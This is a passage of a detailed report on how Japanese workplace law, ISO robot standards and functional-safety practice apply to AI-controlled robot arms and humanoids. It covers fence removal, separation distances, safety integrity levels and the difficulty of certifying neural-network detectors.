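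The warehouse operator may not know whose AI it is using. Sakuma cited a survey by his association in which about 90% of 47 companies could not tell whether their outside partners used AI. The sample is small and the survey wasn't about robots, but it is relevant because the tasks in the table depend on companies passing information to each other.

### Uptake and the committee's doubts

The ministries surveyed companies in October 2025 and found that 81% knew of the guidelines and 46% used them. Company-wide use had risen from 19% to 35% in a year. The most common use, with 41 responses, was writing or updating internal rules. Only ten respondents had consulted the guidelines for contracts or for quality agreements with outside companies or other departments, the use that would matter most to the four companies in the warehouse.

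These figures probably overstate how widely businesses use the guidelines, because the ministries surveyed members of five associations, mostly in IT. Jitsuzumi, a member of the parent committee, said in March that these companies were the guidelines' main audience and should ideally all be using them. He asked the ministry to present the result as a sign that there was still a long way to go. Fujimoto agreed and said MIC would consider including other industries in the next survey. He added that awareness was lower among local governments.

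Another member, Ochiai, thought the survey might miss some use of the guidelines. Safety standards for financial computer systems, for example, incorporate parts of the guidelines, so a bank could follow them without knowing it. Fujimoto said the survey had not defined "use" and the ministry would look at the questions again. We can learn little about robots from either correction, because the five associations are unlikely to represent most robot makers, integrators and warehouses. Because 72% of respondents used or were considering advanced AI, Hirano saw support for adding physical AI, but that question was not specifically about robots.

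Respondents and committee members complained about the guidelines' length, which METI had already acknowledged, and said the text was hard to search and full of vague words such as "appropriate". In version 1.1, the appendix for users began on page 153 of the appendices. The ministries responded with a draft handbook for beginners and plans for a chatbot that would help each type of company find the relevant passages.

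Kozuka, a legal scholar on the committee, said the section for users was thin, although many future users will know little about AI. He added that managers, legal departments and staff who work with the AI need different advice. Fujimoto admitted that some of the information for users was missing or unclear and said the ministry would consider organising it by the user's job. For the warehouse, this could mean one page for the manager who buys the arm and another for the packer who works beside it.

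Hayashi, by contrast, worried that each revision tends to add more risks and could restrict companies too much. He said the ministries should reconsider risks that have not yet materialised and give more weight to the serious ones. The minutes contain no direct reply. Applied strictly, his test might remove from the guidelines the risk of a robot learning a dangerous shortcut, because the secretariat had found no such incident. Removing it would be a mistake if the first incident could kill someone.

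Some respondents doubted that companies had enough reason to follow the guidelines. One commenter proposed some benefit for companies that comply. The secretariat suggested an award for best practice.

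## Workplace law and robot safety standards

Japan's Industrial Safety and Health Act of 1972 requires employers to protect workers from dangerous robots, whether or not the robots use AI. Labour inspectors can enter a warehouse, and the authorities can order its operator to stop using a dangerous robot arm. Unlike the AI guidelines, the Act carries penalties, and an employer who breaks its main safety duties risks up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen.

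The detailed rules are in the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health, which MHLW issues under the Act. The Ordinance leaves many technical questions open, so employers, robot makers and system integrators turn to international standards. These are voluntary, but since 2013 MHLW has accepted conformity with ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, as grounds for letting a robot work without a fence.

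### The first deaths and the rules of 1983

Japan's first fatal accident with an industrial robot happened in 1981, according to a manual by the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association (2017), *機能安全活用実践マニュアル 産業用ロボットシステム編*. Kenji Urada had gone in to repair a robot at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant when its arm pinned him against another machine. Kazuyuki Fujimori explains in a research report on the Act that the general rules for machines were not enough to prevent such accidents, because robots posed dangers that older machinery did not. In June 1983 the labour ministry added four articles on robots to the Ordinance.

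By 1988 the ergonomist Mitsuo Nagamachi had described ten fatal robot accidents in Japan. His count doesn't give an accident rate because it doesn't include how much time people spent near robots. Today employers have to report work injuries, and MHLW sorts the serious ones by the object that caused them. Industrial robots have their own category, but it doesn't separate arms that replay taught movements from arms that run on learned models. The official figures therefore can't show whether AI has made robots more or less dangerous. A wheeled robot without an arm would probably be in a different category.

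### Which robots count

Under the Ordinance, an industrial robot is a machine that has a manipulator and a memory device and can move the manipulator automatically using stored information. The movements include stretching, bending, turning, and moving up, down or sideways. JARA's summary of the law, *産業用ロボット関連法規(抜粋)* (2018), also lists the exceptions. The main one covers robots whose motors are each rated at 80 watts or less. The others are machines that only repeat one simple movement in a fixed sequence, machines the ministry's labour standards chief has recognised as harmless, and robots still under research and development.

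The definition dates from when robots were taught their movements and stored them as a list of positions. A VLA generates new movements as it runs, but its learned parameters are also stored information, so an arm controlled by one probably meets the definition. A humanoid with arms probably does too, but a delivery cart without a manipulator does not.

The 80-watt threshold is a crude measure of danger. It applies to the largest single motor, so an arm with seven 75-watt motors is exempt. Power is also force multiplied by speed, so a low-power motor can push hard if it moves slowly. Ignoring losses, an 80-watt motor that moves a gripper at 0.25 metres per second could push with 320 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016, limits steady force on a person's hand to 140 newtons.

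The exception for research and development matters for new AI robots because many of them first reach workplaces as prototypes. A company testing a humanoid among warehouse staff might argue that the robot articles don't apply yet. The company would still have the general duty under Article 20 of the Act to prevent danger from machines.

### What the employer must do

Article 150-4 of the Ordinance covers a robot in normal operation. If contact with it could endanger workers, the employer must put up a fence or enclosure, or take other measures that prevent the danger. The other three articles deal with the times when people have to go close:

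- Article 150-3 covers teaching. The employer has to set rules for the work, such as how fast the arm may move, and make sure that someone can stop it immediately.
- Article 150-5 covers inspection, repair, adjustment and cleaning, for which the employer must normally stop the robot.
- Article 151 requires checks before teaching starts, including of the brakes and the emergency stop.

Article 59 of the Act also requires special training for dangerous work, which under the Ordinance includes teaching and inspecting robots. Workers who teach robots must receive at least seven hours of training in theory and three in practice.

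These rules fit a VLA badly. The Ordinance defines teaching as setting, changing or checking the order, position or speed of the arm's movements while within the arm's reach and with the power on. An engineer who moves the arm by hand to record a demonstration is teaching it. A packer who asks from outside the arm's reach for the shampoo to go in the left carton is not teaching it, and neither is a developer in another city who sends a retrained model that changes every movement the arm makes. The developer therefore doesn't need the training required for teaching, and nor does the packer, although the developer may affect the packer's safety far more than the engineer does.

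The Act puts much weaker duties on the companies that make machines. Under Article 3, those who design, manufacture or import them must try to help prevent accidents. MHLW's *機械の包括的な安全基準に関する指針* (2007), its general guidelines on machine safety, describes how makers should try to assess and reduce risks and what they should tell the buyer. The Act is stricter about some machines, such as boilers and cranes, which need official permission or must meet structural standards before anyone may use them, but these rules do not cover industrial robots. A robot maker can therefore sell an arm without any state inspection. The developer of the AI model inside it has no clear duty under the Act, because a model on its own is hard to class as a machine.

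### Two ways to remove the fence

By the early 2010s, makers wanted to sell robots that could work beside people, but employers did not know whether Article 150-4 allowed such work. MHLW settled the question in a notice of 24 December 2013. Its leaflet for employers, *産業用ロボットと人との協働作業が可能となる安全基準を明確化しました* (2013), explains two ways to use these robots without a fence.

One way an employer can take down the fence is to assess the risk and conclude that contact with the robot can no longer endanger workers. Article 150-4 then doesn't apply. The Act otherwise only tells employers to try to assess risks, but an employer who wants to remove the fence this way must do the assessment, record the result and keep the record. MHLW asks employers to pay particular attention to the force and energy of the arm, the chance that it will trap someone against a nearby structure, and its shape, such as a sharp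 edge or a part that sticks out at eye level.

The ministry gave examples of sufficient measures in a companion notice, *産業用ロボットに係る労働安全衛生規則第150条の４の施行通達の一部改正に当たっての留意事項について* (2013). To address the risk of trapping, the employer can leave at least 500 mm between the arm and the nearest structure, or choose an arm that people can push away by hand when its power is off. To limit force, the employer can use an arm whose construction, rather than its control system, guarantees that it stays below the limits that ISO was then preparing and later published in ISO/TS 15066.

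That condition is useful for AI robots because an arm too weak to break a finger remains so whatever commands its model outputs. But the guarantee covers only the arm. If a robot controlled by a VLA picks up a box cutter, it has a sharp edge that it didn't have when the employer assessed it.

In the second way, the employer relies on the robot's designer, manufacturer and installer, who must have followed both parts of ISO 10218. The employer must use the robot within its stated conditions. The three companies have to prepare a technical file and a signed declaration of conformity. The file contains drawings, calculations, the risk assessment, the remaining risks and any test results. The companies can declare conformity without a third party.

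MHLW wrote these requirements for machines that stay the same after delivery. The declaration has to identify the robot by details such as its model, type and serial number, but it doesn't have to give the software version. If the integrator installs a new VLA a year later, the serial number will be the same and the old declaration will still look valid. A careful employer would ask for a new assessment, because the employer could be in breach of Article 150-4 if the updated arm turned out to be dangerous.

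### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

The Diet amended the Act in May 2025, mainly to protect self-employed people who work alongside employees. According to MHLW's leaflet on the amendment, the changes take effect in stages. Since April 2026, a main contractor's duty to coordinate safety on a shared site has also covered the self-employed. From January 2027, MHLW can require reports on their accidents, and from April 2027 they will have duties of their own, including taking safety training before dangerous work. These duties would apply, for example, to a freelance technician who teaches robot arms.

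MHLW had planned to delete Article 27 of the Ordinance in April 2027. The article bans employers from using machines that lack required safety devices or fall short of state standards. On 20 November 2026 the ministry proposed keeping it, as reported in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *規格外の機械の使用禁止、インターンも対象に残す 厚労省が規則27条の削除を見直す省令案* (2026). Deleting it might have left interns and volunteers unprotected, because they are neither employees nor self-employed. Interns can also be exposed to robot hazards, but the article has little direct effect on robots because the state has no structural standard for them.

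The most important review for AI robots began in November 2025, when MHLW convened experts on machines that operate without a driver or an operator on board. The cabinet's regulatory reform plan had called for the review. The panel's interim report, *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2026), appeared on 29 June 2026. It draws mostly on evidence about construction machines, cranes, forklifts and similar vehicles, and farm and forestry machines, but the panel says its conclusions can also apply to AI robotics.

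One of the panel's two criteria for classifying machines is who controls the machine in normal operation. A machine is autonomous if people only start it, watch it and stop it in an emergency. It is remotely operated if a person always keeps the initiative and can take over at once, even if software makes some of the movements. A remote operator should handle only one machine at a time where the Act regulates that type of machine, while one person may watch several autonomous machines.

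The panel also distinguishes mixed workplaces, which people and machines share, from controlled zones, where only machines are meant to work. A zone has to stay in the same place for some time, such as a working day, so an area of five metres around a moving machine doesn't qualify. Makers of humanoids therefore can't claim that each robot carries its own zone. The employer should estimate the risk in a zone from the chance that someone enters, the chance of an accident if they do, and how severe it would be. An employer who wants to use the zone as the only safeguard would need an outside assessment of how well it keeps people out.

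The panel wants much more in mixed workplaces. The draft summary of its report describes an autonomous machine that detects people all around it, including their posture and movement, decides on its own whether to avoid them, and slows down or stops. Nearby workers should be able to see that it is running autonomously and to stop it. Engineers now use learned models for tasks like recognising posture, which raises the separate question of whether a safety function may depend on AI.

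None of this is binding yet. Working teams for each type of machine are to turn the principles into specific measures, and the draft summary includes robots with physical AI as one type. According to the report, some machines with physical AI are not currently covered by any machine-specific rule. After the teams' work, MHLW may amend the law or write guidelines, and the panel also wants it to consider third-party certification. The panel mentions those who use, sell, lend or coordinate machines as possible duty holders, but its examples do not include companies that only train a robot's model.

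### The standards employers rely on

The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association teaches designers Japanese law alongside ISO's three levels of machinery standards. Type A standards apply to all machines, type B standards cover one aspect of safety or one kind of protective device, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. Japan publishes its own versions as Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS), which are also voluntary unless a law or an official notice refers to them.

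| Standard | Subject | Japanese version |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment and reduction for all machines | JIS B 9700 |
| ISO 10218-1 | The industrial robot itself | JIS B 8433-1 of 2015, based on the 2011 edition |
| ISO 10218-2 | The robot installed for a particular use | JIS B 8433-2 of 2015, based on the 2011 edition |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Robots that share space with workers | TS B 0033 of 2017 |
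| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | JIS B 8445 of 2016 |

ISO 12100 is the type A standard. The designer first defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that people could foresee, then lists the hazards and reduces the risks in three steps. A guidebook from the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association presents these steps as the basic principles of machine safety, and their order matters:

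1. Remove hazards or reduce them through the design itself, for example by choosing weaker motors and rounding sharp edges.
2. Protect people from the hazards that remain, with fences, light curtains and emergency stops.
3. Tell users about whatever risk is left, through warnings and instructions.

Under ISO 12100's order of safety measures, a warehouse shouldn't put up a warning sign where it could have put up a fence. It is less clear where the good behaviour of a vision-language-action (VLA) model belongs in that order. A developer might train the model to move gently near people and call this safe design. ISO 12100 does include some control design in the first step, but learned behaviour gives much weaker assurance than a motor that can't push hard, because the model may behave differently in an unfamiliar scene. ISO is revising the standard, and construction machinery makers told MHLW's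 panel that the standards below it would then be revised too, with those for particular machines taking several years.

ISO 10218 applies these principles to industrial robots. In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts, the first major revision since 2011. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the work took nearly eight years. The Robot Report quotes Carole Franklin, a standards director at the American robot industry association, on the new classifications, which sort robots by mass, force and speed so that small and weak ones have lighter functional safety requirements. ISO also moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into part 2.

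The revision of ISO 10218 took eight years, and when it began, nobody was selling robot arms that ran on vision-language-action models. The 2013 notice from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare cites the 2011 editions by year. An employer whose arm was built to the 2025 edition can avoid disputes over which edition applies by using the risk assessment route instead.

Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, according to its scope description (ISO, 2025). An arm without a gripper, a load or a place to work has few definite hazards, so part 2 covers the finished installation, which is usually the integrator's job. A robot foundation model is even less complete than a bare arm, but the standard has no part for such models.

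ISO 10218-1 also excludes medical and healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. It covers an arm that packs cartons in a warehouse, but not the same arm if the owner moves it into a store to hand goods to customers.

### Service robots and wrong decisions

ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for some of the excluded robots. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, machines that support a person's body, and machines that carry people. A revision extends the standard to service robots in general, including those in commercial use. Japanese companies were among the first to have robots certified to the standard.

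ISO 13482 comes closer than ISO 10218 to dealing with a robot's judgement. The 2014 edition has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. A maker must ensure that a wrong decision doesn't create an unacceptable risk of harm, either by making the decision more reliable or by limiting its consequences. If a care robot might confuse a cup of cleaning fluid with a cup of tea, the maker could improve the robot's ability to tell them apart or prevent it from serving anything it hasn't positively identified.

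This is a sensible requirement, and it applies to a VLA as well as to an older program. But the clause gives the maker a goal but no measure of success. Someone still has to decide how many cups to test, with which labels and in what light, and what error rate is acceptable when an error could poison someone.

Some robots don't fit either standard well. At a METI strategy meeting in February 2026, a member named Ishida called for a new safety category between industrial and service robots, to suit conditions on construction sites. These sites are closed to the public but have no fixed robot cells, and their layout and the people on them change constantly.

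### How far away a person has to be

A robot without a fence can protect people by stopping before they reach it. Standards writers call this speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot has to slow down or stop when the distance falls below a minimum. ISO/TS 15066 gives the formula, shown here for constant speeds:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

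- S is the minimum distance between the person and the robot.
- v_h is the speed of the person, which designers take as 1.6 metres per second if the system doesn't measure it.
- v_r is the speed at which the robot moves towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake.
- T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is how far it travels while braking.
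- C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the warehouse arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, needs 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 0.15 metres while braking. The table shows the combined distance the person and the robot travel, before allowances for reach and measurement error.

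| Distance covered | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| By the person | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 m |
| By the robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 m |
| By the robot while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 0.89 m | 1.93 m |

A laser scanner wired to a safety controller could plausibly react in 0.1 seconds. If a large AI model first has to recognise the person in a camera image, the reaction might take 0.5 seconds. Every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the required distance between the person and the robot, because both keep moving. The circle that has to stay clear around the arm therefore grows from about 2.5 to 11.7 square metres. In a narrow aisle, the arm would stop whenever someone walked past, and the operator would be tempted to switch the monitoring off.

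The person covers 1.28 of the 1.93 metres, so a faster detector helps more than a slower arm. If a separate scanner stops the arm, the VLA that plans the picks can run at any speed, because only detection and stopping count towards the reaction time. This is a practical reason, in addition to the legal ones, to keep the scanner separate from the VLA.

The designer also has to use the longest possible reaction time rather than the average. If a model normally responds in 0.1 seconds but takes 0.5 when its processor is busy, the robot always needs the distance calculated for 0.5 seconds. Network delays also count if the model runs on a distant server. The braking figures have to hold for the heaviest load, which the designer may not know if the arm can pick up anything it's told to.

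The formula also has no term for failing to detect a person. A camera model that misses someone crouching behind a carton gives that person no protection at any distance. Z_d accounts for error in a person's measured position, while the detector's reliability falls under functional safety standards.

### Robots that have to keep their balance

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it has stopped. A two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power may make it fall on someone nearby. A falling humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres from its feet, and the formula above doesn't allow for that.

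In 2025 an ISO working group took up ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It covers legged robots and tall machines on two wheels, but not a humanoid upper body on a stable base. The working group has to define a safe stop for these machines. A humanoid could kneel or sit down before cutting its power, but this takes time and depends on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. The robot might also be carrying a crate at the time.

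The standard is for industrial workplaces. A humanoid robot in a care home would need further safeguards, because residents may be too frail to step aside and the robot may be supporting one of them when it loses its balance.

### Japanese experts in the standards committees

JARA organises the Japanese side of the work of TC 299, ISO's robotics committee, including preparing Japan's positions and drafting the JIS versions of its standards. Japanese robot makers have a strong commercial interest in this work. About 70% of the robots they ship go abroad, according to JARA's *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* (2025), so a standard that suited only Japan would be of little use to them. The European Union's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, gives exporters another reason to follow international work closely.

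A JARA document describes the society the association would like to see in 2050 and how robots could contribute to it. JARA expects large language models to let people talk naturally with robots and to reduce the need to teach robots each movement. It also expects AI with cameras to widen the range of work robots can do, and warns that connected devices are open to cyberattack. The document has sections on safe cooperation between people and AI robots, on risk and governance, and on strategy for standards. These industry aims are not binding, but they matter because JARA also prepares Japan's contribution to the standards that MHLW accepts.

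AIST supplies much of the technical expertise. Yoshihiro Nakabo, a deputy director at one of its research centres, leads working groups in standards committees for robotics and for small electric delivery vehicles, as he notes in *ロボティクスSWG活動報告* (2026). He is also a member of MHLW's panel on unmanned machines. AIST also contributed to the standards for service robots. During a NEDO project from 2009, it helped develop safety tests for personal care robots while ISO was drafting ISO 13482. Japan later wrote JIS Y 1001, a standard on how companies that run service robots should manage safety. It proposed the standard to ISO, which published its own version as ISO 31101 in 2023. ISO 31101 is unusual because it addresses the operator. A restaurant with a serving robot would use it to organise staff training, inspections and accident response.

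Companies take part through RRI's subgroup on the safe use of AI, which AIST leads and which meets jointly with J-AISI's robotics group. In *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (2026), Nakabo lists members including Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Electric, Hitachi, Panasonic, Fujitsu and the certification body JQA. The group can carry experience from trials into standards quickly because several people work on both. However, the companies he names mostly make or sell technology, and people who work beside robots may notice different dangers. The international committees have a similar bias. For example, the convenor of the group that revised ISO 10218 came from Universal Robots, which makes robots that work beside people.

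### When the task is open-ended

All of these standards depend on a description of the robot's intended use, which is hard to write for an arm with a vision-language-action (VLA) model. If staff can ask the arm to do anything it is physically able to do, the description covers almost everything and gives the designer very little guidance.

A discussion group on physical AI at an AIST workshop in August 2026 looked at this problem for robots that do housework, cook or provide care. In its slides, *フィジカルAIの品質管理* (2026), the group says that nobody has drawn up a proper list of hazards for such work. Some actions are unacceptable even though they involve no flame or sharp object. Hazards can also arise during a task, for example when a robot drops a plate and leaves sharp pieces on the floor.

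The group also criticised how researchers test these robots. Benchmarks check one task at a time, while a real robot does many in a row, and a mistake in one can make the next dangerous. By the usual measure, a robot also succeeds if it completes its task unsafely, for example by swinging the shampoo past a packer's face to put it in the right carton. The method in ISO 12100 still works for weight, speed, force and pinch points, which stay the same whatever the robot is asked to do. It works less well for hazards that depend on what the robot is holding and why.

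Government officials have noticed the same gap. At a March 2026 meeting on the AI Robotics Strategy, participants said that safety standards and rules were not keeping up with the technology, and that ministries should revise them together based on trials. Trials will help with common hazards but are less likely to reveal a rare combination, such as a leaking bottle, a wet floor and a new employee, before it hurts someone.

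The workshop group proposes first working out how wide a range of tasks a robot can do safely, then building it only for that range. For the warehouse arm, the range might be closed packages of up to two kilograms, with no glass, blades or chemicals, and nobody within two metres. An integrator could assess that with existing standards. But the robot would lose some of the flexibility that made the VLA attractive, and the group admits that people may not want a robot designed to be safe. The group also asked who should take on the risks that remain outside the chosen range, which in a Japanese workplace fall mostly on the employer.

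## Whether an AI model may perform a safety function

A safety function is something a machine does to protect people, such as stopping when a worker steps too close to its arm. Engineers usually give this job to simple sensors and controllers. With AI robots, they have to decide whether a learned model may do it instead, or whether a separate conventional system must always be able to overrule the model. Japan's workplace rules don't settle this, because they require employers to prevent dangerous contact without specifying the technology. The main obstacle to using a learned model is that there is no accepted method yet for showing that a large neural network works, as there is for a light curtain.

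### Three policies for one robot arm

Fujiwara, Nakabo and colleagues (2017) proposed three policies for using AI in machinery in a short conference paper, *ロボット安全に基づいた人工知能安全三方針*. J-AISI adopted them in its robotics safety guide, *AIロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026). The policies build on the principle that designers should keep the safety-related system separate from the rest of the machine. According to J-AISI, a designer can put AI outside that system, put it inside, or use it to replace a person.

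J-AISI left the question of how to prove safety under each policy to a later edition, but ordinary safety practice gives some idea of what a designer would have to show.

An AI model can control a robot without performing a safety function. For example, a vision-language-action (VLA) model may move a warehouse arm while a laser scanner connected to a safety controller can stop the arm. The designer then has to show that the scanner and controller work, that the VLA can't disable or delay them, and that they deal with the hazards in the risk assessment.

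A test protocol from MHLW for a trolley that follows a worker shows what this evidence could look like. The examiner first checks documents to confirm that the designer chose a reliability target that suits the risk, kept the safety parts independent of the parts that control the trolley's normal functions, and calculated that the design meets the target. A tester then pulls a mannequin at 2 metres per second with the trolley following, and stops the mannequin. The trolley passes if it stops at least 30 cm short of the mannequin. The mannequin must wear work trousers in a common colour, presumably because dark cloth reflects less of a laser scanner's light. The examiner doesn't need to know how the trolley plans its route, so the same test would work for a trolley with a learned planner.

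The designer still can't ignore the VLA completely. If it often swings the arm towards people, the scanner has to intervene more, and each intervention is another chance for something to go wrong.

The AI is inside the safety-related system if a camera with a neural network replaces the scanner. The network can distinguish a packer from a stack of cartons, so the arm doesn't have to stop for the cartons. But the designer has to show how rarely the network fails to detect a person, including someone who is crouching, partly hidden or badly lit, and what happens when the lens gets dirty or the processor slows down. The designer also has to update this evidence whenever the network changes.

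The last policy covers AI that replaces a person. Suppose a remote operator used to look into the bin and decide which items the arm could safely pick up, and a model now makes that decision. J-AISI compares this to a self-driving car. Functional safety can ensure that the brakes respond to the pedal, but it is hard to use for judging whether the driver should have braked. J-AISI proposes making the AI itself more reliable and comparing its results with those of human drivers.

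For the arm, an evaluator could give the model and experienced operators the same bins, including some with leaking bottles and broken glass. The evaluator should count dangerous picks separately from failed ones. Even then, the model might match the operators on average but make mistakes that no operator would, such as packing a leaking bottle of bleach with rice crackers.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

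IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The greater the risk that a safety function has to reduce, the higher the level it needs. The standard sets a range of failure rates for each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure | Chance of failure on demand, for rarely used functions |
|---|---|---|---|
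| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The hourly rates apply to functions needed more than once a year, including any that stop an arm when workers pass. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from working when needed. A fault that stops the arm unnecessarily doesn't count as dangerous.

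Robot makers more often use the performance levels of another standard, ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e. Level d covers the same range of dangerous-failure probability per hour as SIL 2. In a worked example from MHLW, opening a gate in a fence cuts power to a valve, which shuts off the compressed air that drives the machine. To reach level d, the designer uses a structure in which a single fault can't disable the function, parts with at least a medium expected time to dangerous failure, and some automatic fault detection. The gate also has to be far enough away that the machine stops before anyone can reach it, and the designer can calculate or measure all these properties.

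Safety functions become harder to perform when there is less fencing between the robot and the worker. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association's leaflet *機能安全が可能にする機械の安全確保* describes three ways for a robot to hand an object to a worker. In the simplest, the worker opens a gate and the robot stops. In the next, the arm reaches out through an opening, with light sensors and a speed monitor as safeguards. In the most complex, there is no fence, and several sensors track the positions and speeds of the worker and the arm. An AI vision system would be most useful in this last case, where a failure would also be most dangerous.

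### Why a neural network is hard to certify

Engineers estimate hardware failure rates from experience with parts that wear out or break. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 mainly requires developers to avoid mistakes through detailed specifications, reviews and tests, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Neither approach suits a neural network well. Its processor can work perfectly while the network misidentifies a packer in a shiny raincoat as a plastic-wrapped pallet, and a reviewer can't trace that error to a line of code.

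Yutaka Oiwa of AIST similarly described deep learning, in his slides *AIエージェント時代の品質と安全* (2026), as a kind of software whose logic nobody has built in. He noted that conventional software also has bugs, but that deep learning differs in the nature of its bugs and in the reason a system works correctly.

Testing could in principle replace a review of the logic, but it would take a very long time. Suppose a designer wants to show by testing alone that a person detector has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the minimum requirement for SIL 2. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when λ is 10⁻⁶, so T must be about 3 million hours. That is 342 years for one arm, or about four months for 1,000 arms running continuously. A single dangerous failure during the test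 would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. After retraining the network, the designer would have to start again or justify applying the old results.

An accuracy figure can make a detector seem safer than it is. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, a detector that recognises them 99.99% of the time misses someone about once every 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous use. To meet SIL 2, it could miss no more than one approach in ten million.

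If their mistakes were independent, two such detectors would together miss only one approach in 100 million, which would be good enough. But two networks trained on similar pictures will probably miss some of the same people. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner or a pressure mat is better because the devices detect people in different ways.

Long tests also leave doubts about situations nobody thought to include. The physical AI group at AIST's August 2026 workshop pointed out that testers can only try particular cases and can't be sure what happens between them. It made the same objection to claims that a car could drive hundreds of millions of kilometres without a particular accident. The group suggested estimating how common each type of situation is before testing, and using varied trial users to find cases the designers had missed.

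### International standards for AI in safety systems

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published their first report on this problem, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), in January 2024. They write that it is hard to guarantee how a machine-learned function will perform, or to explain why it behaves as it does. They are more optimistic about models based on a known scientific relationship. A model that predicts an arm's braking distance from its speed and load is easier to justify than one that recognises people, because engineers can check the braking model against the laws of physics.

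The international technical report sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI: performing a safety function, controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and helping engineers design safety systems. The first two correspond to the Japanese policies of putting AI inside or outside the safety-related system. The Japanese paper has no policy for AI as a design tool, and the international report doesn't treat AI that replaces a human operator as a separate use.

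ISO and IEC then distinguish usage levels, according to how much influence the AI has on a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network stops the arm when it recognises a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network looks for early signs of a fault in the scanner |
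| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An AI model writes code for the safety controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can't make decisions automatically | An AI model helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A VLA swings the arm towards people and makes the scanner intervene more often |
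| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A separate camera system counts finished cartons |

They also sort AI technology into three classes. For Class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can identify the properties the AI needs and ways to demonstrate them. For Class III, nobody knows which properties and methods would be enough. A small network that only recognises people and doesn't change after installation might qualify as Class II. A large VLA would probably be in Class III if a designer wanted it to decide when the arm must stop.

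The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this analysis into requirements. J-AISI listed all three parts as under development in July 2026:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. It sets limits and extra measures for each kind of AI technology, depending on the usage level. The experts were still discussing how to ensure the quality of training data and of the learning process.
- Part 2 gives guidance on AI in safety functions and on conventional safety functions that protect people from AI. It was still at an early stage, as an approved work item.
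- Part 3 gives examples and was at the same stage.

The working group is also considering restrictions on using generative AI to write the safety program for a robot that contains no AI. These restrictions may affect more robots than rules on AI vision would, since an integrator can use a coding assistant on any project. Until the new specification is ready, a designer who wants to put a neural network in a safety function has to persuade customers and assessors case by case.

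### Japan's guidelines for machine-learning quality

AIST has been working on the kind of evidence such a designer would need. In 2018 it set up a committee on machine-learning quality with specialists from more than ten companies, and the members have met almost weekly since, according to Oiwa's slides *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026). AIST published its first guideline in 2020 and a second English edition, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022).

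The method starts from what the whole product must achieve in use. The developer then sets safety, performance and fairness targets for the machine-learned part, and works towards them through nine internal qualities. For the arm's person detector, one is whether the training data covers enough situations, such as packers kneeling or carrying boxes. Another is stability, which is poor if a small change in the image makes the network fail to detect someone. Others concern the model's accuracy, the reliability of the program around it, and whether quality is maintained during operation.

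The guideline also has seven AI safety levels. Four of them roughly correspond to the SILs (Oiwa, 2023), which helps a developer decide how much care a model needs. The levels govern how strictly the developer manages quality, so meeting one doesn't prove that the model fails as rarely as a conventional SIL 2 system.

AIST's companion guide, *機械学習品質マネジメントリファレンスガイド* (2023), shows how hard the method is to carry out. It contains five invented examples, including a self-driving car and a driverless transport vehicle. The guide acknowledges that the quality work fell short of its targets because there was too little useful data. The transport vehicle is the closest example to a warehouse robot, but the guide covers only its business requirements, not the quality checks. The guide is therefore more useful as a template for keeping records than as proof that the method makes a robot safe.

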